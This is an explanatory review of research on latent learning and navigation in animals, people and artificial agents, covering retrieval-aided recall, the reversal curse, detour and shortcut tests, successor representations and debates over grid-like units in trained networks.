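The imitation agent had a lot of help. Every route it received came from the same maze, began at or near its current position, and passed within view of the target object. It could therefore copy an old route until the object appeared. The object was then at most two squares away, and the agent could move diagonally. But walls did not block its view, so the object might be in the next room, with the door some distance away. The agent often failed, even though copying a route and leaving it at the right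 moment requires much less than a map of the maze.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that carrying out a long series of actions towards a new goal is harder than recalling a single fact. The reinforcement-learning agent may also have found its old episodes harder to use, because it received them as internal states stored before its weights changed.

### Reciting a fact without being able to use it

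Lampinen and colleagues tried to use training to rule out an obvious explanation for the failures, that the networks ignored objects that brought no reward. Besides earning rewards, the reinforcement-learning agent had to reconstruct the images and text it received. The other networks learned to predict whole sequences, including parts irrelevant to the current task.

Reconstruction may not have required the reinforcement-learning agent to remember what it saw. A network can reproduce the current image by passing the information from input to output and then discarding it, without storing in its weights that this maze has a red sphere in the north-east corner. MERLIN also learned by reconstruction, but it wrote the resulting codes into a memory and could read them later in the episode.

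Predicting a whole sequence demands more, but it did not solve the problem either. The clearest evidence comes from a task with 4,096 codebooks, each of which paired 40 symbols with code symbols from a set of 128. A network read each codebook's definition, which listed all the pairs, along with 64 encoded messages on their own and another 64 preceded by the definition. In some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message.

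After training, the network could reproduce those pairs when given the codebook's name, and it could use them to encode a message if the definition was in its context. When given only the name and a message made up of those symbols, it did no better than chance. It had stored the pairs and learned to encode, but it could not encode from the stored pairs alone. The gridworld results are less specific because they do not show whether the agent's weights lacked the sphere's position or contained it in a form the agent could not use.

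This suggests that the networks Lampinen and colleagues trained failed on held-out pairs and objects because they had no search procedure. They produced each response directly from the cue and the context, and training had never corrected their responses to those pairs and objects. A planner such as PLDM can use its stored predictions to search for a route to a goal that it has never practised.

A network that wrote out the definition first could then encode the message from its own text, since it could do both steps separately. Language models that reason at length before they answer can work in roughly this way. Writing out the stored information first should help most when the question contains a cue for recalling it, as the codebook's name did here.

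### Learning to use a memory

Retrieval largely solved the codebook task and also worked well on a task with reversed facts. Training on larger batches without retrieval, which gave the network more text to learn from, did not help. Retrieving irrelevant documents did not help either, so the benefit did not come from the extra variety in the context.

However, having the right document in the context was not enough. Some documents in the usual training data contained both a fact and a use of it, such as a definition followed by an encoded message. Lampinen and colleagues trained other networks without these documents but with retrieval throughout. These networks still did well on familiar questions but scored only about 12% on the latent tests for reversed facts and 6% on those for codebooks.

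To learn to use the retrieved documents, these networks seem to have needed simpler examples, in which the information appeared close to where it was used. In principle they could have learned without such examples, because relevant documents were present throughout training. The reinforcement-learning agent also depended on simpler examples. Its usual episodes had five targets in the same maze, so remembering an object it passed on the way to one target could help it find the next. When each episode had a single target, the agent still found trained objects but failed with the held-out ones, even with retrieval.

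The imitation agent is an exception, since it benefited from retrieval with only one target per episode. Perhaps its retrieved routes matched its current position so closely that copying them was enough. It also needed fewer mazes. It benefited from retrieval with only 100, while the reinforcement-learning agent, trained on the same number, did poorly on held-out objects despite retrieval. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the training method or the format of the observations may explain the difference, but leave the question open.

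More mazes plausibly help, at least for the reinforcement-learning agent, because an agent that is often in an unfamiliar maze has to learn within the episode. If it saw the same few mazes repeatedly, it could store routes in its weights and do without its memory. People also seem to adjust how they learn to the examples they get. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) taught a rule-learning task to 530 people and to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They varied how diverse and how repetitive the examples were, then tested whether the learners could apply the rule to new queries and recall past ones. People and transformers responded to these changes in very similar ways.

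So retrieval does not remove the ambiguity about reward that MERLIN's result raised. Knowing the position of a particular red sphere may have earned the agent nothing, but training had rewarded it many times for using records of other objects. The experimenter also chose the relevant episodes with the test in mind, whereas a working agent would have to find them among everything it had stored. In the journal version of June 2026, Lampinen and colleagues added an experiment in which performance fell as the number of retrieved memories rose, so an agent that retrieved many memories to avoid missing the relevant ones would lose some of the benefit.

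Lampinen and colleagues' interest in retrieval comes from complementary learning systems, a theory that the hippocampus quickly stores single experiences while the cortex slowly builds up general knowledge. They propose that the hippocampus also makes old experiences available for new purposes. The animal evidence is mixed. Kimble and Greene reported in 1968 that rats with hippocampal damage showed no latent learning, unlike the rats in the later experiments that Stouffer describes.

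### The reversal curse

Researchers knew of a similar failure in language models before the gridworld experiments. Berglund and colleagues named it the reversal curse. A model that learns "A is B" in training often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A", though it usually can if the original sentence is in its context.

The way these models learn offers an explanation. A standard language model assigns a probability to a text by predicting each word, or piece of a word, from those before it:

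p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that training a model on "A is B" directly strengthens its prediction of B from A. The reversed question requires predicting A from B, which the model never practised on that sentence.

Lampinen and colleagues tested this with invented facts, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies that fep are meeker than dax. Their networks learned 20,000 facts in one direction and 19,800 of the reversals, so they had plenty of evidence that "fiercer" and "meeker" are opposites. The networks could recall the 200 facts whose reversals they hadn't learned, and they could reverse a fact when it was in their context. Without retrieval, they got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right.

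The maze agent's situation is similar. Training strengthened the steps that follow from "this maze, blue pyramid", and the agent saw the red sphere only along the way. When the agent is told to find the sphere, something it had only passed becomes the cue. The comparison is imperfect because an agent in a maze can look around and correct a wrong turn, whereas a language model that must answer at once cannot. A low score on reversals is therefore clearer evidence about the weights than a low score in the maze.

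Changing what a network has to predict can reduce the reversal curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and make the network fill them in. On four sets of reversal problems, these methods succeeded only if training explicitly made the network predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. This helps explain why ordinary sequence prediction fell short in the earlier experiments, since it trained the network to predict every word, but only from the words before it.

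*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) also reports success with standard left-to-right models, by adding to their training data. The curse therefore depends on the training data and objective, and is not an unavoidable property of networks that predict the next word.

### Evidence that weights can do more

Some experiments have found that language models can use facts from training in ways they had not practised. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported training a model on separate documents, some stating that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin and others that Pangolin answers in German. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the model answered in German, although no document had shown it doing so. In 2025, Cook and colleagues found that models trained on a function's code could sometimes work out what the function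 returns.

Lampinen and colleagues reply that associations may be enough to produce the German answers, because "Latent" suggests "Pangolin", which suggests "German", and each link runs in the direction the model learned it. Their own experiments partly support this. In a set of more natural texts, networks without retrieval handled reversals fairly well as long as similar things had similar properties. If all the other birds in the texts have wings, a network can guess that eagles do without having read it. Performance dropped when the researchers chose the incorrect answer options so that such guesses no longer helped.

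Cook's result is harder to explain by association, since working out a function's output takes several steps. Lampinen and colleagues also note that success rates in studies of this kind are usually low, which is a reason not to rely on the ability but doesn't show that it is absent. The evidence supports the limited conclusion that networks often fail to use what they have stored for a purpose that training did not cover, especially when associations don't point to the answer. The 2026 version of their paper moves closer to this conclusion. Its abstract now specifies "controlled, synthetic benchmarks", and they revised their claims and limitations after comments from reviewers.

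Models can also have trouble using information in their context. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models can learn the structure behind a random walk from examples in their context but still struggle to use it for another task, although written reasoning may help. *Latent learning* found only modest benefits from retrieval with the more natural texts. So moving a fact from the weights to the context makes it easier to use, but the network must also have learned how to use it. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models can benefit from exploring without reward, which is another way to gain this kind of knowledge.

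An alternative to retrieval is to train the agent with pretend goals, such as treating the sphere as the goal on a walk to the pyramid, which would give it practice at reaching them. Lampinen and colleagues mention a related method, preplay, in which an agent rehearses routes to other possible goals while it is learning a new environment. These methods avoid having to find the right memory later, but someone has to decide in advance which goals might matter. That is easy in a maze with 20 listed objects and much harder for an agent with open-ended work.

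An agent trained in this way might pass the gridworld test without having a map. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside networks that had overcome the reversal curse and found that they appeared to store the forward and reverse versions of each fact separately, with little sign of a single record that worked in both directions. An agent that practiced with every object could likewise learn twenty sets of responses, one for each target. If someone then closed a door, the agent might have to correct each set separately, whereas an agent with one map would need to change only one connection.

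## What do agents do when the familiar path is blocked?

Blocking an agent's path can help show whether it has a single map for all its goals. However, researchers use "detour" for two different tests, and only one depends on knowing the place. In that test, which includes Tolman and Honzik's blocked-path maze, a known route is closed and the animal has to replan over other routes it already knows. In the other, the animal sees food behind a barrier, often an unfamiliar one, and must walk away from the food to get around it. Calling the first a "detour task" and the second a "barrier task" helps distinguish them.

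A barrier task mainly tests inhibition, the ability to hold back a strong response. The animal tends to run straight at the food, and it fails if it keeps pushing against the barrier. It doesn't need to remember the place, since it can follow the barrier until the way is clear. A detour task depends on memory, because the animal has to choose at a junction where it may not be able to see the block or the food.

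### Food behind a transparent wall

Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena in which an agent gains reward by touching coloured balls that serve as food. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 contest that introduced it. The designers modelled the contest's 900 test tasks on animal experiments, and 36 of the tasks test detours in the broad sense. In some of these, transparent walls form an X, with the agent in one quarter and the food in another. The longer the arms, the further the agent must move away from the food before approaching it.

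More than sixty entrants trained agents for the contest without seeing the test tasks. The best agent solved 12 of the 36 detour tasks, and the top ten averaged 12%. The organisers' website, Animal-AI Olympics, lists higher scores for 30 tasks in which the agent had to wait for a larger reward. The best agent solved 16 of these, and the top ten averaged 34%. Both sets of tasks require some restraint, so a lack of restraint probably doesn't fully explain the poor detour scores, because the agent must also find a way round to the food.

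Lehuger and Crosby (2021), in *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Sparse Reward 3D Environments*, trained agents specifically for the X-shaped mazes. An agent there gets no reward until it reaches the food, which it rarely does by accident, so they added a reward for curiosity:

curiosity reward = distance between the predicted code for the next image and its actual code

One network, trained beforehand on 60,000 views of the arena, compressed each image into a code of 32 numbers. Another predicted the next code from the current code and the agent's action. The agent received a curiosity reward that was larger when the prediction was worse, which encouraged it to leave the glass in front of the food and go somewhere less familiar. The agent practised on 40 easy arenas and then on 18 X-shaped mazes of increasing difficulty. In a preliminary experiment, an agent without the curiosity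 reward could not complete the X-shaped mazes.

The finished agent solved 93.6% of its training mazes and 46.2% of the detour tasks from the contest. With two other ways of encoding images, agents solved 38.2% and 29.1% of the contest tasks. The best score in 2019 was 33%, but those entrants had to prepare for all 900 tasks without knowing what they were, whereas Lehuger and Crosby knew that the test contained X-shaped mazes.

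The drop from 93.6% to 46.2% is more informative. Some of the test mazes had opaque or half-height walls, which the agent had never seen. It seems to have learned more about getting around one kind of transparent barrier than about barriers in general. Part of the problem may have been its visual encoder, since Lehuger and Crosby expect that one trained on opaque walls would have done much better.

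### Newer agents in the same arena

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, trained two widely used agents for 25 million steps each: PPO, a model-free policy-gradient method, and Dreamer-v3, which is model-based. The training included one version of every test task, an advantage the 2019 entrants did not have. Even so, Dreamer would have come 25th of 64 in the contest and PPO 61st, one place below a random agent. Dreamer did better than random on four of the ten levels, but not on the level with static obstacles, from which Lehuger and Crosby took their test mazes.

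The result is weak evidence about the methods. The two best agents of 2019 also used PPO, in customised versions with their own training programmes, and the winner trained for 70 million steps. Standard PPO's poor result therefore probably has more to do with how Voudouris and colleagues trained it than with PPO itself. Dreamer's result does show, however, that an agent that learns a model may still fail to get round obstacles.

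A program with no learning would have come 27th. It headed for any food it detected, and when it got stuck, it moved forwards and to the left or right at random until it was free. This is enough to get past some barriers without a map or inhibition.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) put language models in control of the agent. The models wrote short scripts, such as "turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units", and saw one picture after each script. Their weights stayed fixed, but earlier pictures and scripts remained in context, so the models could learn about a barrier within an episode. Each model made twelve attempts at the obstacle level, three at each of four tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro all had low success rates, similar to those of the ten best agents from 2019 and well below those of children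 aged six to ten.

The researchers then added a worked example to the instructions. GPT-4o rose to the bottom of the children's range, Claude did not change, and Gemini got worse. With only twelve attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance. The models also had trouble steering, often missing a ball narrowly or turning so far at once that they never saw it, and they could write at most thirty scripts per episode. Many of their failures may therefore have had little to do with barriers. All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what language models can do in this arena now.

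### A maze that changes every ten trials

*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* studies detours by subjects who already knew where the goal was and how to reach it. The rats first learned to find chocolate milk at a fixed, unmarked spot on a complete floor two metres square. People learned the same task in virtual reality, with money as the reward. The researchers then removed sections of the floor, leaving gaps that the subjects could not cross. Subjects had ten trials of up to 45 seconds on each of 25 layouts. Each trial on a layout had a different starting point, and later trials required longer and more winding routes.

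Rats and people both reached the goal on the first trial of many layouts, sometimes by nearly the shortest route, and both improved over the ten trials. People did better overall, although rats reached the goal more often in three layouts. The two species also tended to spend time in the same parts of the maze (correlation 0.67).

The researchers compared them with three simulated learners. All three began with perfect values for the complete floor and kept learning throughout the test:

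- The Q-learner tended to stay near the barrier, and often failed when the new route led away from the goal.
- The planner recorded which neighbouring sections were missing and searched its record for the shortest route. It made some poor choices at first, when the record was out of date.
- The learner with a successor representation started with errors like the Q-learner's but was avoiding dead ends after a few trials.

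### How the researchers measured similarity

They first made each program follow the exact path that a rat or person had taken, so that it had the same experience. At every step, they turned the program's values into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / sum of exp(β × V) over all the available moves

Here V(a) is the value of move a, and β sets how strongly the program favours the move with the highest value. The program fits well if it gives high probabilities to the moves that the rat or person made.

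When the corridor from A to G in the five-place maze is blocked, the planner assigns a value of 0.66 to the turn towards A and 0.81 to the turn towards B. The successor representation without replay keeps its old values of 0.71 and 0.58. With β at 10, the probability of turning towards A is 0.18 for the planner and 0.79 for the successor representation. A rat's return to the barrier is therefore about four times as likely under the successor representation as under the planner.

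Across the whole experiment, the successor representation fitted best in 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, and cached values fitted worst overall.

Next, the researchers trained the programs on each rat's or person's earlier runs, then let them run freely 100 times per individual. Of the programs, the planner reached the goal most often. It did better than people in the first five trials of a layout, though not in the last five. But the layouts that people found hard were most like those that were hard for the successor representation. For rats, the successor representation and the planner predicted which layouts would be hard about equally well.

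Finally, they compared the routes by how direct each run was, which way it tended to go, and how close it came on the floor to the programs' runs. By these measures too, both species were most like the successor representation, except that people's routes in the first five trials of a layout were closest to the planner's.

### Why the successor representation fitted best

The planner's success rate was the closest to people's, but the planner did not predict their choices best. It discards old habits too quickly to describe rats and people well. As soon as it has recorded a gap, it plans as if it had never used the route across it. The successor representation updates its predictions gradually, so it continues to favour parts of routes that worked in earlier layouts. Rats and people apparently made similar mistakes. Success rates alone would not have revealed this, which is a good reason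 to record whole routes when testing artificial agents too.

The result does not establish that rats or people store a successor representation. The researchers compared only three simple learners, none of which replayed past steps. A planner with an imperfect memory, or one that sometimes acted from habit, might have fitted the behavior even better. Rats also have aims that were not built into any of the learners. They spent more time than people at the edge of the maze, and the researchers suggest that rats may choose routes partly for safety.

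It is also unclear why people became less like planners over the ten trials. The researchers suggest that planning takes effort, so people stop doing it once they are performing well enough. But the later trials also had harder starting points, and people may have been unable to plan such long routes, however much experience they had of the layout. Giving some people the hard starting points first would distinguish between the two explanations.

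The maze tests shortcuts as well as detours, since a new layout could open some routes while closing others. The subjects also discovered the gaps by running up to them, and Russek and colleagues argued that this lets a learner correct its predictions along the way without planning. First trials are the best evidence of replanning, but even on those a rat could see some of the gaps from a distance, so it did not have to rely entirely on memory.

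### People who know that a road may close

Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017), in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, found more evidence of planning. They adapted Tolman and Honzik's experiment for people, using a grid of 28 squares on a screen that showed only the person's position and destination. People had to find the walls by bumping into them and learn each square's penalty by moving onto it. Most squares deducted 1 point, but some usually deducted much more. One of these deducted 75 points four times out of five and 1 point otherwise. Reaching the goal earned 100 points.

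Because of these costs, the shortest route was often a bad one. In the first experiment, the volunteers had 120 practice trials and then a check that they could find the best route. In the 40 test trials that followed, an "accident" closed the best route 13 times, and the volunteers learned of the closure only when they reached it. They then had to choose between a short route worth less than 40 points on average and a longer one worth 48, so taking the shortest open route would have failed. Of the 19 volunteers whose results counted, 17 reliably took the longer one.

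The longer route had no uncertain costs, so the volunteers might just have been avoiding a gamble. The second experiment ruled this out by putting uncertain costs on every route. When the best route was closed, 27 of 36 volunteers reliably took the best one left, seven took the next best, and two did not replan successfully.

In both experiments, the start and goal stayed the same during the test, so after a few accidents a volunteer could have stored the detour as a response to that particular block. The third experiment varied the start and goal, so volunteers met a block only twice for each pair. Most of the 32 still found the best detour, but five could not, even though they could find the best route when it was open.

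Fakhari and colleagues also compared twelve models. They fitted each one to trials without accidents, then used it with the same settings to predict what people did when a route closed. This is a stricter test than fitting a model to the detours themselves. Model-based reinforcement learning gave the best account.

This may be consistent with the results from the larger maze, where people also looked like planners at first. Fakhari and colleagues had warned their volunteers that a route might close, and the volunteers could work out a new route on a small grid that otherwise stayed the same. In the larger maze, the layout changed repeatedly and people had 45 seconds to reach the goal. People can probably plan detours, and whether they do probably depends on how much work it takes.

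### When a map is worth having

Planning also has drawbacks and risks for an artificial agent. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) examines when planning is worthwhile. The agent sets out each day to find food on a grid with barriers, and can observe only the squares next to it. It estimates its position from its own movements, which sometimes go wrong, so its estimate drifts. In the main experiment, the food stayed in one corner of a 15-by-15 grid, barriers filled 30% of the squares, and about a tenth of the barriers moved every night.

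The planner stores what it saw in each square and on which day. From experience it learns how far to trust memories of different ages, for example that a barrier it saw yesterday is probably still there. It uses these probabilities to draw up a likely map, plans a route to where it remembers food, and plans again if it meets an unexpected barrier. The other agents used simpler methods, and each had a second method to fall back on when the first one failed. The figures are steps to the food over twenty days in fifty grids:

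| First method | Fallback | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the smell of food | Wander at random | 200 | 37 |
| Follow the smell of food | Try the squares least visited today | 99 | 33 |
| Repeat yesterday's path | Try the squares least visited today | 209 | 155 |
| Plan on a remembered map | Try the squares least visited today | 80 | 35 |
| Plan with complete knowledge | None | 15.5 | 14 |

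The smell indicates which moves bring an agent closer to the food, so an agent that follows it is a vector navigator. On a typical day, this agent did about as well as the planner. The planner had a lower mean because it avoided some very bad days, when barriers trapped the other agents in dead ends. Its mean was lower even though it had no sense of smell and the mean includes the first day, when it had no map.

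The agent that used cached responses to repeat yesterday's path averaged 39 steps when the barriers stayed fixed and it made no movement errors, compared with 18 for the planner. With changing barriers and small movement errors, it did slightly worse on average than the agent that followed its nose and wandered.

When the planner tracked its position accurately, its advantage over the smell-following agent grew with the size of the grid, and in some settings it needed less than a thirtieth as many steps. But as movement errors became more common, it recorded barriers in the wrong places on its map, and eventually the smell-following agent did better. An agent that fails a detour task may therefore be planning well from a wrong estimate of its position.

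Madani and colleagues also stopped some planners from updating their memories after the tenth day. These planners could still plan, but they could no longer record that a route had closed, and their performance fell as the barriers continued to move.

### Closing a passage on a trained network

For a deep network, the equivalent question is whether its weights can still change after the passage closes. If they can, the network may eventually find the new route by trial and error, as the Q-learner does in the five-place maze. Its success then shows that it can relearn. If the weights are frozen, the network has to rely on its observations and any memory it keeps within the episode.

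Madani and colleagues also tried a DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and let it keep learning. On a grid without barriers, it averaged 80 steps over the first 20 days and 20 steps over 200 days. When barriers filled a tenth of the squares, its learning became unstable, and on some grids it still needed tens of thousands of steps after several days. Moving the barriers every night made such failures more common.

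This result is better evidence of how slowly the network learns than of how it handles detours. In a proper detour task, the experimenter closes a route after the agent has mastered it, but the DQN often failed to master one. Madani and colleagues tried only a few settings and gave the network little experience by the standards of deep reinforcement learning, so with longer training it might well have learned the routes.

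A fairer test would train a network until it reliably takes the shorter of two familiar routes, then freeze its weights and block that route out of sight of the junction. A network without memory could not pass, because when it returned to the junction after reaching the barrier, it would receive the same input as before and choose between the routes with the same probabilities.

A network with memory could retain information about the barrier and choose differently when it returns to the junction. Sequence models, including those trained on taxi routes and then given detours, can use the text in their context in a similar way. As in the five-place maze, the relevant result would be the first choice back at the junction.

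## Do agents take a shortcut they have never used?

An agent can take a detour using only connections it already knows, but to choose an untried corridor because it probably leads to the goal, it needs at least a rough idea of the goal's distance and direction. The best-known evidence that an artificial agent can take such a shortcut comes from *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), in which Banino, Barry and colleagues tested a DeepMind agent in two mazes with new shortcuts, one of them modelled on Tolman's sunburst maze.

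### A network that keeps track of its position

The agent depends on a network that does path integration, as the mice in the circular arena seemed to do. To train the network, Banino and colleagues simulated a rat wandering around a square arena 2.2 metres wide. At each step, the network received the rat's speed and rate of turning, and had to estimate where the rat was and which way it was facing.

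It gave its estimate as the activity of simulated place cells. Real place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. For a rat at position x, the correct activity of simulated cell i was

cᵢ = exp(−|x − μᵢ|² / 2σ²) / S

where μᵢ is the centre of the cell's preferred area, σ sets the width of that area, and S is the sum of the exponentials for all the cells. Other simulated cells stood for headings. Training compared the network's output with the correct activities at every step, so the network learned from right answers and not from rewards. After 15 seconds of wandering, its estimate was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 for an untrained network.

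The network's last layer before the output had 512 units, and about a quarter of them resembled grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that send input to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many places, arranged in a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Different groups of grid cells have different spacings, and the network's grid-like units also fell into three clusters, with spacings of about 47, 70 and 106 centimetres.

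A single grid cell is ambiguous because it fires in many places, but cells with different spacings can jointly give the displacement between two points. Suppose that along a straight line one group's firing repeats every 50 centimetres and another's every 70. The agent is at 120 centimetres and the goal is at 180. In the first group's cycle the agent is at 20 and the goal at 30, so the goal could be 10, 60 or 110 centimetres ahead, or 40 behind, and so on. In the second group's cycle the agent is at 50 and the goal at 40, so the goal could be 10 behind, or 60 or 130 ahead, and so on. The smallest displacement that fits both is 60 centimetres ahead, and the next smallest is 290 behind.

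### A remembered goal

Banino and colleagues then built the network into a larger agent that could see and learned to act from rewards. A second recurrent network, the policy, chose the agent's movements. At every step it received the current picture, the last action and reward, and the activity of the layer with the grid-like units, which served as a code for the agent's position. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the program copied the position code and supplied this copy, called the goal code, to the policy from then on.

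So the researchers supplied much of what a shortcut requires. They trained the position code on correct answers, and their program stored the goal's position at the right moment. The policy still had to learn to compare the code for the agent's current position with the stored code for the goal and turn the result into movements.

The agent first had to find an unmarked goal in an open arena. The goal was in a new place in each 90-second episode. Once the agent had found it, the program moved the agent somewhere else, and the agent usually went straight back to the goal. It earned 10 points per arrival and averaged 289 points. A comparison agent averaged 238 when it received the activities of simulated place cells, instead of the grid-like code, for both its own position and the goal's.

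The place-cell agent had exact information about its position, so the other agent's better performance was not due to more accurate position information. Banino and colleagues think place cells are a poor basis for computing long vectors. Two points further apart than the widest place field have no active cells in common, so comparing place-cell activity at the two points gives little indication of the distance between them.

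### Two mazes with new shortcuts

The simplified sunburst maze had five parallel corridors between the start and the goal, each with a door at the near end. At first only one door was open. After the agent reached the goal once, the program opened all five doors, returned the agent to the start and let it make as many trips as it could in the rest of the 90 seconds. The network's weights stayed fixed throughout.

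The agents had trained in other mazes, with a new layout and goal in every episode. There, doors opened and closed at random each time the agent reached the goal. These are the average scores over 100 episodes:

| Agent | Training mazes with changing doors | Sunburst maze |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-like position code | 284.3 | 124.1 |
| Place cells | 90.5 | 60.9 |
| Baseline with no position code | 48.7 | 59.7 |

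The grid agent strongly preferred the doors on the most direct routes, but the other two did not reliably use them. If each arrival earned the usual 10 points, the grid agent made about twelve trips per episode and the others about six.

These scores are weaker evidence of inference than they look, because once the agent has reached the goal through a new door, it can remember that door and use it again later in the same episode. Only its first choice after the doors open tests whether it inferred where a corridor led. Banino and colleagues write that the agent took direct routes as soon as they became available, but the scores and the counts of doors used combine first choices with later ones.

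The two comparison agents are also of limited use because they had not mastered the training mazes. A professional game player scored 240.5 in those mazes, well above both agents. The agents' poor results in the sunburst maze may therefore reflect a general difficulty with doors and corridors.

The second maze, the double E-maze, deals with this problem better. It had a central room with three corridors on each side, and the goal was at the bottom left or bottom right. The lowest corridor on each side offered the shortest route, but doors at both ends sealed it throughout a billion steps of training, so the agent could neither enter it nor see inside. One of the other two corridors on each side was open at any time, chosen at random after each arrival at the goal.

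In training, the grid agent and the place-cell agent did about equally well. Banino and colleagues then froze the weights, let each agent reach the goal once and opened every corridor. They report that the grid agent used the new shortcut, while the comparison agents kept to the longer routes they had learned. The place-cell agent's failure is more informative than those of the other comparison agents, because it had shown that it could find its way around the maze.

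The corridor also meets the strict definition of a novel shortcut. The agent had never received a reward after stepping into the corridor, so it could not have cached a response for walking down it. But the agent might still have had a more general response, such as entering any open door on the side where the goal lies.

### Changing the goal code

Banino and colleagues tampered with the agent's goal code in the open arena to test whether the agent used it. The results apply to the shortcut mazes only if the agent navigated the same way in both.

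In one test, after the agent had reached the goal six times, the goal code was replaced with the position code of a random point it had visited. The agent went directly to that point and circled around it, although it had never found a reward there. This is the best evidence in the study that the agent was heading for a remembered position, because a chain of turns learned on the way to the real goal would not have taken it there.

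They also trained a version of the agent that never received a goal code. It averaged 123 points, compared with 289 for the full agent and 112 for the baseline, so information about its own position helped little without a record of where the goal was.

Next they trained simple probes to read the vector to the goal, meaning its distance and direction, from the policy's internal activity early in each trip. The probes were more accurate on the grid agent than on the place-cell agent. Less accurate readings tended to be followed soon afterwards by less accurate paths, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.22.

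Finally, they silenced a quarter of the units in the agent's goal code. The agent had trained with random parts of this code missing, so that the damage would not disable it completely. It averaged 126.1 when they silenced the most grid-like units, compared with 152.5 when they silenced units at random and 151.7 when they silenced units that were active in irregular patches.

The difference is about 17%, which seems small for units that supposedly make the vector calculation possible. Banino and colleagues suggest that training with missing units taught the network to manage without any particular ones. That is plausible, but it makes the experiment a poor measure of how much an ordinary agent depends on those units. The comparison, which silenced random units, also spared those that strongly signalled the agent's heading. Some grid-like units signal heading too, so silencing them may have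 removed directional information that the comparison left intact.

DeepMind's announcement, *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Kumaran and colleagues, 2018), described the grid-like units as critical for vector navigation. The experiments support the weaker claim that the goal code as a whole was critical in the open arena and that its grid-like units contributed more than its other units.

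### What the agent had already learned to do

The corridors were new to the agent, but it had practised finding newly opened doors. In its training mazes, the doors changed after every arrival at the goal, so repeating the last successful route would often have led to a closed door. Training therefore rewarded the agent for looking for an open door that led towards the goal. In the double E-maze, it had also learned that either of two corridors might be open, and the new corridor was the next in the row.

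The result is still informative, because the place-cell agent had the same experience with doors and did not use the shortcut. But the agent that used it may have extended a practised strategy to a new corridor, and we cannot tell whether it would have done so without the practice. Banino and colleagues also trained agents in mazes whose layout changed between episodes but which had no changing doors. Testing those agents in the sunburst maze would show whether practice with doors was necessary.

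Even without such practice, an agent could succeed with no map of the corridors. The vector navigator in the five-place maze had no map and still took the new corridor, although a blocked corridor trapped it. Banino's agent handled walls better. In mazes with several rooms and no changing doors, it averaged 346.5 points, compared with 261 for the professional player, and it also did well in larger mazes than it had trained in. Banino and colleagues conclude that it combined vector navigation with a way of getting round barriers. It might have remembered how the rooms connected, or headed for the goal and followed any wall in its way. The shortcut mazes can't show which it did, because both methods lead through the new door.

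The agent's success is therefore good evidence that it used metric information, but gives little reason to think it had a full metric map of the walls and corridors.

### Did the grid-like units emerge by themselves?

Banino and colleagues presented the grid-like units as emerging when a generic network learns path integration. If so, their agent would support the idea that animals have grid cells because path integration requires them. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete dispute this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022).

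Researchers trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the network type, the training method and the form in which the network had to report its position. Most learned to estimate their position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though a single high-scoring unit was enough for a network to count as having them.

Whether grids appeared depended on how the networks were trained to report their position. Networks trained to give coordinates did not develop grids, nor did networks trained to predict place cells with simple bumps of activity like the ones in Banino's formula. Grids appeared when each target place cell was active at its centre and suppressed in a ring around it. Real place cells do not have this ring. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target cells varied widths and several preferred areas each, as real place cells have, the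 networks still tracked their position well but the grids disappeared.

Banino and colleagues had used simple bumps and still found grid-like units in all 100 networks they retrained. But they trained the networks with dropout, which silences units at random, in this case half of the layer at every step. Without dropout, no grid-like units appeared. So both groups found that learning path integration is not enough by itself to produce grid-like units. They disagree about how natural the extra conditions are. Banino and colleagues compare dropout to the noise in real nervous systems, while Schaeffer and colleagues think researchers chose such details because they produced grids.

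Others defend the link between grid cells and path integration. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argue that hexagonal grids develop in path-integrating networks whose units cannot have negative activity, and offer a mathematical theory of why. In reply to the 2022 criticism, they said this theory already explained which targets produce grids, and they released code in which simple bump-shaped targets also produced a lattice.

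Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) reran that code in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. The lattice was square, not hexagonal. It vanished when they reduced dropout or changed the learning rate or the training algorithm, although the networks still tracked their position well. They also argue that the theory concerns the patterns in the training targets and applies equally to networks that receive no information about movement.

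A recent review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), is more favorable to path integration, which on its account explains only part of the grid pattern. It describes models in which the need to encode position efficiently produces hexagonal grids whose axes point in different directions. Adding path integration to these models aligns the axes, as in real grid cells.

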